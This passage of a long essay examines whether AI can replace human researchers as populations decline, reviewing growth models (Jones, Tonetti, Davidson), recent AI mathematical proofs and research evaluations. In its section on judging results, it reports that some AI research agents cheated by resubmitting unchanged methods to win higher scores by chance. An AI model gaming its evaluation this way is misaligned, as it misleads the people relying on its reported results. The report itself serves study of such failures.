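Three decades after Charles, the biologist Paul Ehrlich made the opposite mistake. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) he predicted that population growth would outrun the food supply and that hundreds of millions would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed far fewer. Plant breeders developed wheat and rice varieties that yielded much more, and the world population growth rate, about 2% a year when the book appeared, was already close to its peak.

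Charles projected a falling birth rate forward just before it rose, and Ehrlich did the same with rapid population growth just before it slowed. Ehrlich's failed forecast also supports part of the case for AI, since people used new ideas to do what he had thought impossible. But breeders found those ideas because people were hungry and governments and foundations paid for the work, not because the population was large.

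As a boy, the economist Scott Sumner heard Ehrlich speak. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, Sumner writes that Ehrlich's mistake left him skeptical of all forecasts about population and living standards. India's and China's harsh attempts to reduce births also made him wary of governments that act on such fears. China's birth rate had plunged before the one-child policy began in 1980, and then rose for several years. Yet Sumner cannot think of a logical reason why today's pessimists are wrong, because none of the apparent causes of falling birth rates looks likely to go away.

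### Summers and the return of secular stagnation

*Secular stagnation* (Backhouse and Boianovsky, 2015) traces the phrase in its title to a passing remark by Hansen in 1934. Economists largely forgot Hansen's theory until November 8, 2013, when Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, suggested reviving it at an International Monetary Fund conference. Summers had noticed that even the housing bubble before 2008 had not overheated the US economy, and that the recovery afterwards was weak although the financial panic had ended years earlier. He suspected that people wanted to save more than firms wanted to invest, even with interest rates near zero.

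Economic events since 2021 count against this idea. US inflation reached about 9% in mid-2022, a sign of too much spending relative to supply. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to more than 5% by mid-2023. By Summers's reasoning, that should have caused high unemployment, but unemployment stayed low and the economy grew by almost 3% in both 2023 and 2024. Even in Japan, where the population had been shrinking for more than a decade, inflation rose above 2% and the central bank ended negative interest rates.

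Supply problems caused some of the inflation. Governments also borrowed heavily during and after the pandemic, and public borrowing is one of the remedies for secular stagnation. So Summers could argue that economies recovered because governments used the remedy, and he had warned early in 2021 that the United States was about to overuse it. This defense preserves the theory as a description of the 2010s, but not the idea that an aging population leads to decades of low interest rates and weak demand whatever the government does.

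### How far to trust today's forecasts

These failures are a good reason to distrust any population forecast for a century ahead, including reassuring ones. Forecasters still change their minds quickly, as the UN has done about whether world population will peak this century. Projections of recovering birth rates and projections of collapse both depend on guesses about people not yet born.

But the earlier baby boom is a poor reason to expect another. Between the wars, fertility was below replacement for only 10 to 20 years in most of the countries concerned, whereas in England and Wales it has now been below replacement for more than 50. Fertility is also lower now. At South Korea's recent rates, each generation is less than half the size of the last, while Carr-Saunders was alarmed by a shortfall of a quarter. In 1937 Sandys could also point to growing populations in Russia, China and India.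 Prospect now describes a forecast that fertility for the world as a whole will fall below replacement by mid-century, and Fernández-Villaverde thinks it already has.

Postponed births could still account for some of the current decline. The Resolution Foundation points out that British women who delayed having children in the past eventually caught up with earlier generations, and that we won't know for about 15 years whether those born in the late 1980s and early 1990s will do the same. The baby boom shows that a recovery is possible, but nobody predicted it, and demographers still have no theory for predicting when another might occur.

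The economic forecasts carry over even less well, because Hansen and Jones worry about different shortages. In Hansen's theory, an economy has the workers and knowledge to produce more but too little spending to employ them. This causes unemployment and very low interest rates, and a government can respond by spending more or taxing less. In Jones's models, everyone who wants a job can have one, but growth still fades because too few people are looking for ideas. Extra spending would help only if it paid for more research, and a shrinking population would eventually limit the research too.

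So the inflation of 2022 is evidence against Summers but has almost no bearing on Jones's models. The postwar boom also has almost no bearing on them, because the population was growing then and the number of researchers was growing much faster, and the models also predict rapid growth under those conditions.

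## Whether AI can replace human researchers: what growth models say

If an AI program could do everything a scientist does, each running copy would add one to N, the number of researchers in the idea production function. If AI can do only part of a scientist's job, what it adds to N depends on how much the parts of the job rely on one another. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of lecture slides by Jones (2025), draws on a model he published in 2019 with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. In that model, production and research are both collections of tasks that machines gradually take over.

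### How tasks combine

Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, and r₁ and r₂ measure how much of each gets done. Total research effort is

R = [½ r₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ r₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. If σ is above 1, a laboratory could skip one task and still get results. If it is below 1, the laboratory needs both, and a task that improves slowly limits overall progress.

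At σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to R = 1/(0.5/r₁ + 0.5/r₂). For example, a laboratory might have 10 chemists who design drugs and 10 who test them, each doing one unit of work a month.

1. Without AI, r₁ and r₂ are both 10, so R = 10.
2. AI makes design ten times as productive. Now r₁ = 100 and R = 1/(0.005 + 0.05) ≈ 18.
3. AI makes design infinitely productive. R rises only to 1/0.05 = 20.
4. The designers retrain as testers, so r₂ = 20 and R = 40.

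The laboratory ends up producing four times as much research, and two-thirds of the gain comes from moving people to the task AI can't do. Further progress in AI design won't raise its output above 40.

### Why automation can stand in for population growth

Real research involves many tasks. Let h be the share that people still do, and suppose that machines do the rest so cheaply that those tasks never slow research.

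1. L researchers concentrate on the share h, so each remaining task gets 1/h times as much human effort as it would if people did everything.
2. The formula then gives R = L × (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)).
3. If L grows by n a year and machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, research effort grows by n + x/(1−σ).

A falling h therefore has the same effect as a rising L. Unlike schooling, automation can keep raising research effort as it nears its limit of 100% of tasks. Going from 80% automation to 90% halves h, and so does going from 90% to 95%. At σ = 0.3, each halving multiplies research effort by about 2.7. As long as h keeps shrinking by a steady percentage, research effort can grow steadily with a constant population.

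Growth can accelerate if machines do every task in both production and research, because machines build more machines. Suppose an economy invests 20% of its output in machines, 5% of its machines wear out each year, and each dollar of machinery produces 40 cents of output a year. The stock of machines grows by 0.2 × 40% − 5% = 3% a year. Once better technology doubles output per machine, the stock grows by 11% a year, and after a second doubling it grows by 27%. The extra output also pays for more research, which improves the machines again. Economists call growth explosive when its rate keeps rising like this.

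In a review of such models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

One slow, essential task can prevent both results. If people must always do 5% of the tasks, h stops falling at 5%. Research effort is much higher than before, but it then grows only as fast as the number of researchers and their skill at those last tasks. If the number of researchers is shrinking, research effort eventually shrinks too.

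### How much past growth came from automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure how far this process has gone. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several US industries and estimate how much of each task machines did in different decades. In private business as a whole, machines did about 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The human share fell from 67% to 19%, or by about 1.7% a year.

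They then split TFP growth into two parts. One is the improvement in people's own work, together with any other sources. The other is the extra improvement from machines, which counts in proportion to capital's share of income:

1.2% a year ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, and this accounts for practically all TFP growth.

Finally, they worked out what would have happened if firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never used them for new tasks. Cloth might have become almost free, but people would still have typed every letter. Capital's share of income, which actually rose from 35% in 1950 to 42% in 2023, would have dropped to almost nothing, so further improvements in machines would hardly have mattered. TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been at least 87% lower.

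That figure assumes σ = 0.3, and at σ = 0.1 it falls to 57%. Jones and Tonetti chose a low value because most studies find that machines replace workers imperfectly. They also point out that computers' share of US income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000 even though computing power has grown enormously, as expected if σ is below 1.

The ChatGPT estimates are a bigger weakness. Jones and Tonetti themselves call this measurement "heroic." If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the result no longer holds.

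### Infinite software and simulated futures

They use the same formula to estimate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software is about 2% of US GDP, so infinite productivity in software would raise output by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by 50% at σ = 0.5 and by about 19% at σ = 0.3.

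*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), an essay in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, makes the argument for a wider audience. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

In the software example, every other task stays as it is today. The example is not a forecast, because people with unlimited free software would use some of it to automate other jobs.

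Jones and Tonetti's simulations do let machines take over more tasks. Research in their model uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy, so automation speeds up both. New ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which leads to more ideas. They ran two main versions:

- **Machines keep improving as they have in private business.** Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth had stayed constant.
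- **All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry,** or 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In Jones's slides from May 2026, updated figures put growth in the fast version at 13% by 2040.

Once the equations predict infinite income, they no longer describe a real economy, which would run short of land and energy first. In the slow version, the results look the same for 75 years whether people always keep 3% of the tasks or machines eventually do them all. How fast machines improve therefore matters much more for this century than whether some tasks will always need people.

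Some of the inputs are guesses. Jones and Tonetti chose the rate at which people get better at their tasks, 0.5% a year, by "introspection." They also assume that the population grows by 1% a year forever, while people who worry about depopulation expect it to shrink.

### Models in which growth runs away

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a semi-endogenous model, but divides research into sectors that help one another. Better software can speed up chip design, for example, and better chips can run more software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

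In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Weak links do not prevent this if machines take over tasks fast enough.

This contradicts Jones and Tonetti less than it seems, since growth explodes in their fast version too. The main difference is that their slow version continues the trend of the whole economy since 1950, while Davidson and colleagues continue the recent trend of AI. An earlier piece, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, estimated the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating AI progress on its own: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology, and 80% for making more chips.

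In the software loop, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it gets from each unit of computing power. Better efficiency works like population growth among automated researchers, but if nothing else improves, the tasks that still need people hold up research. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks.

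Tadepalli estimates how many times AI capability and efficiency each double when cumulative research effort doubles. AI progress can keep accelerating without extra computers or people only if both numbers are above one. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both are so uncertain that progress accelerates in only 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency improvement matters most, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of about ten. He leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and a shortage of it could stop the acceleration even if both numbers are above one.

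If efficiency doubles less than once for each doubling of research effort, an explosion is ruled out, but the gain can still be large. Suppose that efficiency doubles 0.8 times, that this holds for all research and not just research on AI, and that capability is no obstacle. In effect, β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, then drops from 3 to 3 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.6. If technology grows by 1% a year today, then with no additional people or computers it would be about 119% above its present level after a century, compared with 59% at β = 3.

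MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and think that may be an understatement. They observe that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI grows more than 500 times as fast as that of people. This growth adds little to total research while AI's contribution is small. But if AI does 1% as much research as people do and its contribution grows tenfold each year, it matches the human contribution after two years, and after three, total research effort is 11 times what people could do alone.

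Adding the two contributions like this assumes that AI can do whatever people can, so progress is never held up by tasks that only people can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would speed up less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Their forecast is therefore more plausible for mathematics and computer science than for medicine.

### Whether past automation is a guide to AI

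In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) finds Jones and Tonetti's account of the past reasonable but doubts that its parameters will hold for AI. He cites a forecast from their January draft that output will be only 4% higher by 2040 than it would be without any acceleration. In their model, new ideas improve machines at every task in the same proportion, but Coey expects firms to direct research at the tasks that are holding them back. He would also treat AI programs as digital workers whose number can grow quickly, and allow for AI that improves AI in particular. He suggests that the rate at which ideas get harder to find might also change if AI helps scientists search and combine earlier work. He offers all of these as suggestions, and admits that making them is much easier than building the model.

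The blog Bayesian Investor objects to the fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data show a long tail of tasks that machines are slow to take over, but most of the data come from a time when each machine did one job. The blog predicts general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Human labor would then no longer be the weak link, so it would not matter how much a labor shortage limits output. The date for robots is a guess, but the criticism of the data is fair, because the series end between 2017 and 2023 and can show little of what recent AI does.

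The blogger thinks Jones and Tonetti's model would produce similar forecasts if it included faster automation. If so, better evidence about AI's abilities should settle much of the dispute. But *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than about how fast AI will progress.

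AI might also change which discoveries firms look for. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model firms that use AI to combine ideas from distant fields. Their rivals have AI too, so each invention earns profits for a shorter time before a better one replaces it. Beyond a certain level of automation, firms may switch to safer, smaller improvements. Knowledge can still grow faster if those improvements come often enough.

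### Offsetting a population decline takes much less automation

Explosive growth requires a very different amount of automation than replacing missing researchers does. Suppose the number of human researchers falls by 1% a year, σ is 0.3, and ideas get harder to find at the usual β = 3, with no duplicated effort. Technology is growing by 1% a year today, and people do 19% of tasks. The 19% is Jones and Tonetti's estimate for private business, and the share in research could be quite different.

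| Goal | Growth in research effort per year | Human tasks machines take over per year | Tasks people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the decline in researchers | 0% | 0.7% | 9% after a century |
| Keep technology growing by 1% a year | 3% | 2.8% | 1% after a century |
| Make a century of that progress in a decade | About 80% | 34% | 0.3% after a decade |

Machines would have to take over about half of the remaining human tasks in a century to cancel out the decline. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast requires them to take over nearly all of those tasks in ten years. So someone who finds that forecast absurd can still expect AI to make up for the missing researchers.

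In Jones's pessimistic scenario, AI is only the latest invention to keep growth at 2% a year for a while longer. That should satisfy anyone whose main worry is depopulation. If AI only offset the population decline, it would achieve less, because growth still fades when research effort is constant.

To cancel the decline, AI would have to add about 0.7 points to the measured pace of automation, raising it from 1.7% to 2.4% a year. The existing 1.7% would be more than enough by itself, except that machines were presumably taking over research tasks during the decades when research productivity fell, so estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find already include their help. A pace of 2.4% seems achievable, since Jones and Tonetti estimate 3.2% for the software industry and 4.2% for computers.

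If people must always do some tasks, machines would eventually stop replacing them, though not soon. If those tasks make up 5% of the total, machines can still reduce the human share from 19% to 5%. This would multiply research effort by about 6.7, enough to offset a 1% annual decline for 190 years.

A more serious problem is that the table takes the pace of automation as given, while in Jones and Tonetti's model it depends on growth. With fewer people, new ideas arrive more slowly, so machines improve more slowly and take over fewer tasks. If a 1% increase in research spending eventually raises income by more than 1%, the extra income pays for a further increase in research, and growth feeds itself even with a constant population. If income rises by less than 1%, the feedback dies out, and long-run growth is still proportional to population growth.

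Jones and Tonetti's estimate is 2.06% if all machines improve like computers, but only 0.95% if automation continues as in the past. In the second case, a steady population decline would still end growth, though slowly. If income grows by 1% a year at first and the population shrinks by 1% a year, their equations imply that growth takes about 65 years to halve, compared with about 22 in Jones's model without automation. The 0.95% figure is also too close to 1% to be reliable. In the January draft, the same estimate was above 1%, so growth did not depend on a rising population.

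## Whether AI can replace human researchers: what has been observed

The growth models do not establish how much of a researcher's job machines can do. A researcher has to choose a problem, solve it or run experiments on it, judge whether the result is right, and get other people to use it. As of December 2026, AI matches or beats the best experts at many problems that someone else has stated precisely. There is less evidence on the other stages, and it is more mixed. If those stages are weak links, they will limit the pace of research however fast AI solves problems.

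### Solving a stated problem

In the autumn of 2026, AI settled several of the most famous open questions in mathematics and theoretical computer science. On October 6, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast way to do it. In Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, says that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

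On November 24, OpenAI released an AI proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Doubling the size of two very large matrices therefore makes multiplying them take about 4.8 (2^2.25) times as much work, compared with 8 times for the schoolbook method. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, according to Andreas Maier (2026).

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, appeared the same month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that it came via Anthropic's model Claude and is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Then, in papers dated December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar (2026), it constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

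Some of this year's mathematical results needed little human expertise. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) notes that in a few cases, the people who prompted the AI agents (models with tools such as web search and programming) had no formal mathematical training.

Chandra and colleagues tested more ordinary research, using 50 unpublished calculations collected from theoretical physicists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. With web search but without hints, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of $2.33. It missed a problem that required working backward from a curve to the equation that produced it. The researchers had first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found errors in the experts' own solutions. Without web search, the model still got 46 right.

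Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because known techniques are enough to extend a known result. Checking only final answers may also overstate what the models can do. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored the parts of each physics problem separately. The best of the five models they tested completed 68% of the problems that involved deriving published results. On problems that changed the theoretical conditions, the best score without tools was 74%. Most models did better with tools, but they still made conceptual errors and left out arguments.

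#### Why checkable fields come first

A program can check a Lean proof step by step without human judgment, so developers can reward a model for correct proofs during training without paying experts to read them. The checker also makes a model useful even if most of its attempts fail. If a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 100, it has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one in 300 independent attempts, and the checker can identify it. Without a checker, a mathematician might have to read hundreds of plausible failures.

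Nobody can check a new drug that way, because each attempt needs a laboratory and then patients, and a trial can take years. The autumn proofs are therefore strong evidence about mathematics and programming, but much weaker evidence about medicine and energy, the fields where Thiel thinks progress stalled.

### Choosing a problem

People had posed the famous problems long before AI solved them. Chandra and colleagues explain that in physics, too, calculation comes late, after somebody has built a theory, asked an interesting question about it and turned that question into something calculable. In their experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on details that physicists find dull, and are bad at switching to an easier, equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. The researchers offer this as a reason why agents have made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics,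 though they admit they cannot quantify it.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tried to measure such judgment. They asked AI safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and score again. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores and asked models which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, answering correctly for 60% of the pairs. Guessing would get 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would get 77%.

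With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even the best model, Fable 5, may have been little better than chance. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions, which implies it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that addressed the same one. Baig and colleagues suspect that on those pairs models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question.

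Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, so better problem solving does not seem to have improved this kind of judgment. But the test measures agreement with researchers' tastes, so a model that judged better than the researchers could also score badly. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. Before discussion and filtering, agreement among the researchers was only 53%.

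### Designing and running experiments

AI does much better when somebody has already chosen the problem and the measure of success. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight problems in AI development, such as choosing data to train a language model, and had at least two human experts attempt each one. The models and experts only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI program wrote the code. Each model or expert had up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

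Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing the models and the experts needed to reach the same score. A model gets a multiplier of 2 if it matches in 20 hours what the best expert achieved in 40. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3 (plausible range 1.15 to 4.4), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Models are improving faster in how quickly they reach good results than in how good their final results are. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

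In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents try to reduce ten alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves badly, such as deceiving or flattering users. Existing tests can measure all ten. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They invented training methods, tried them on small open models and read one another's results. The agents reduced all ten failures.

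For comparison, 28 experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

The conditions favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after a test. The agents learned from every failure, and their score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which must have looked good by luck. Still, cheap trial and error is a real advantage. At the prices Chen and colleagues use, $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher, five agents cost about $130 for 6.4 hours, excluding computing time, and one researcher costs $1,200 for eight.

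#### The CRISPR-like system

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense that biologists adapted for editing genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, roughly the number of hours a person works full-time in ten years.

How far the agents did this on their own is in dispute. CNN (2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot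 read them.

A complete record of the instructions the agents received would help settle this. Even if they had no guidance, they completed only the part of the work that a computer can do. In early October, nobody knew what the enzymes were for, and finding out takes experiments on real molecules and cells.

### Judging results

Agents that produce many results create a lot of checking work. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues caught the cheating with other AI programs. This worked because the researchers had written down the rules in advance. AI can be an excellent judge when there is a definite right answer. For example, it has found errors in physicists' solutions.

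More AI judges would not necessarily catch more mistakes. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which leading models from four companies tended to make the same errors in chemistry and physics, with correlations above 0.8. Ten human referees are better than one partly because they overlook different things. Shared blind spots would lower λ in the idea production function, since a million AI researchers would often duplicate each other's work and mistakes.

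Scientists are already letting some AI mistakes through. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* describes how a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University audited almost 2.5 million biomedical papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited a work that does not exist. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

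That is still under 0.4% of papers, and 91% of the affected papers had only one or two such references. Topaz's team also used AI to find them, and critics wanted more detail about how. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, thinks inaccurate or biased references to real papers are a bigger problem. Looking up a reference is one of the easiest checks, so if authors, referees and editors skipped it in 2,810 papers, they probably missed subtler errors too.

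### Output, novelty and quality

Scientists who use AI publish more. In a study of 2.1 million preprints reviewed by Castellacci and colleagues, output rose by 24% to 89% among researchers who adopted language models, depending on their field and background. The gains were largest in the social sciences and humanities and among non-native English speakers, which suggests that much of the benefit is faster writing. Complex prose used to be a sign of a better paper, but among papers written with AI it is now a sign of a weaker one.

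A study of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences found that researchers who used AI published three times as many papers as others and received almost five times as many citations. AI may not have caused all of that difference, since productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. The same study linked AI use to a 4.6% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists, as work moved toward subjects with plenty of data.

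Castellacci and colleagues add that novelty and breakthroughs have not increased to match. But much of the evidence they cite is too old to show the effects of generative AI. Park, Leahey and Funk's study of disruptive papers, for example, stops in 2010. Little research has yet measured whether AI has made science more original.

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses newer data from 7.2 million computer science papers published from 1990 to 2025. It counts a noun as an idea if at least ten papers use it in two consecutive years. After the 2012 advance in image recognition and again after the Transformer, a 2017 design that led to today's language models, the number of ideas in use climbed toward a higher ceiling than before and then fell below it. The fall was modest the first time and severe the second. Since 2022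 the number has started to bend downward, even though the boom in language models is still under way.

They blame crowding. More than half of the researchers' 919,000 recorded changes of subfield ended in AI, and when a winning approach attracts nearly everyone, few people are left to work on the alternatives that might produce the next one. The same cycle appeared in structural biology after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes.

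Nouns are a crude proxy for ideas, and Lu and colleagues say that their finding on language models needs more years of data. Their papers also predate the proofs of autumn 2026. But AI agents doing research could make the crowding worse. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed methods to reduce flattery, and 98% of these were of a single type taken from the dominant literature. This did not visibly hurt the agents' scores on a well-defined task, but it might matter more when a field needs a new approach.

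### Putting results to use

The autumn proofs may take a long time to raise living standards. For instance, the exponent of matrix multiplication describes how the number of operations grows as matrices become very large, so a method with a lower exponent can still be slower on the matrices that engineers multiply.

Most of AI's measurable effect on the US economy so far has come from spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, estimates that building data centers has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Neither figure includes productivity gains. In November, Furman also saw a small increase in productivity, but called the signs "debatable and not large."

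In July, Furman estimated that US labor productivity had grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019 and that AI had contributed perhaps half a percentage point in total, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. Productivity grew by about 14% over those six and a half years, so AI's share of that growth would be around one-thirtieth.

Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same outlet that the productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, and that TFP had fallen according to the figures for 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find small effects from AI so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

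Furman is optimistic about the future. He thinks perhaps 10% of firms have learned to use AI well, while most have hardly begun and some are losing time on experiments. His best guess is that labor productivity growth will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, far below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley expect. That extra percentage point would still be more than three times what Jones thinks population growth has contributed to US growth.

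None of these figures is a good test of whether AI can replace researchers. They mostly reflect office workers and programmers using AI. Carollo and colleagues also finished most of their analysis in June 2026, and a discovery made this autumn could take a decade or more to affect TFP.

### Helping researchers or replacing them

Suppose ten researchers who use AI produce 30 useful results a year instead of 10, and then five of them leave. If AI only helps researchers, the remaining five still produce three results each, and output drops to 15. If AI can replace the five who left, output stays close to 30. Most of the evidence so far concerns what people and AI produce together, so it cannot distinguish between the two cases.

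*AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026) comes closer to describing replacement. Furman believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what his 35-person staff at the Council did, but he adds that reproducing past work is different from working out what to do next. This is one person's estimate about an office that gives economic advice. Many of his friends and former colleagues reacted badly when he said in October that he would choose today's AI systems over 20 staff members.

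Even AI that only helps could make up for missing researchers for a while. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, a one-time gain that multiplies each person's output by m keeps total research effort at or above its old level for ln(m)/0.01 years. Keeping *technology* growing by 1% a year is harder. If ideas get harder to find at Jones's rate of β = 3, research effort must grow by 3% a year, so output per researcher must grow by 4% and the same gain lasts only a quarter as long:

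| Output per researcher multiplied by | Where the figure comes from | Years it offsets the decline | Years it sustains 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | Smallest rise in preprints | 21 | 5 |
| 1.89 | Largest rise in preprints | 64 | 16 |
| 3.5 | Furman's estimate for his staff | 125 | 31 |

These figures are generous, because a rise in preprints does not mean an equal rise in ideas, and Furman's staff were not looking for discoveries. On these figures, the AI already in use might offset a slow decline in the number of researchers for a couple of decades, if even the smallest rise in preprints reflects real progress. But it would not keep growth steady for long unless AI kept improving, including at the stages where people still do most of the work.

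#### Who learns to do research

AI that takes over only part of a researcher's job could also reduce the number of people who can do the rest. Some of the calculations that GPT-6 Astra solved for a few dollars used to make good first projects for physics students, and Chandra and colleagues think it no longer makes sense to assign them just to get the answer. Castellacci and colleagues worry that young scientists will lose the practice that teaches them to judge a result or recognize a good question.

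Similar fears about calculators and statistical software proved wrong, but a calculator takes over one narrow step, while a language model can also do the reading, writing and analysis that make up a doctorate. Castellacci and colleagues cite two experiments with people learning to program, in which access to a language model made no difference to learning on average. Learners who asked for finished solutions covered more material but understood less of it, while those who asked for explanations understood more. So the damage is avoidable, provided that students have a reason to ask for explanations even though it is slower.

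### Measurements that would show substitution

AI makes papers easier to write whether or not they contain anything new, so counting papers will not settle whether it can replace researchers. A better test would compare similar research groups that have the same AI but lose different numbers of people, for example through retirements or budget cuts. If AI replaces researchers, the groups that lose more people should produce nearly as many results that outsiders go on to use.

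Research groups could also record how many hours people spend on each stage of a project. If AI replaces people only at solving problems, they should spend a larger share of their hours choosing problems and checking answers. If it replaces researchers altogether, people should spend fewer hours per useful result at every stage.

The fairest test of judgment would be to have models and experts each pick projects, then to carry out all of them and compare the results after a few years. This would avoid TASTE's main weakness, which is that it treats researchers' preferences as the right answer. It would be slow and expensive, but funders already pay for many projects whose outcomes they could compare.

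Jobs and pay would also help show whether AI is replacing scientists or helping them. Mihov points to radiology, where AI now reads scans but hospitals want more radiologists than before, because each one can handle more images. If demand for scientists also rises as AI improves, AI is mainly helping them. Falling demand would suggest that AI is replacing them, as long as research output holds up and budgets have not been cut.

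Research productivity is the measure closest to the stagnation argument. Bloom and colleagues based their count of researchers on research spending, so if laboratories pay for AI instead of people, the calculation needs a separate count of human researchers. Sustained growth with fewer human researchers would be the clearest evidence that AI is replacing them, but it would take many years to appear.

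## How a delay to AI compares with the pace of demographic decline

If AI can eventually replace human researchers, population decline is a strong reason not to delay AI only if the decline would do serious damage during the delay. Proposed delays range from six months to several decades, while populations change over generations.

### Proposals to delay AI

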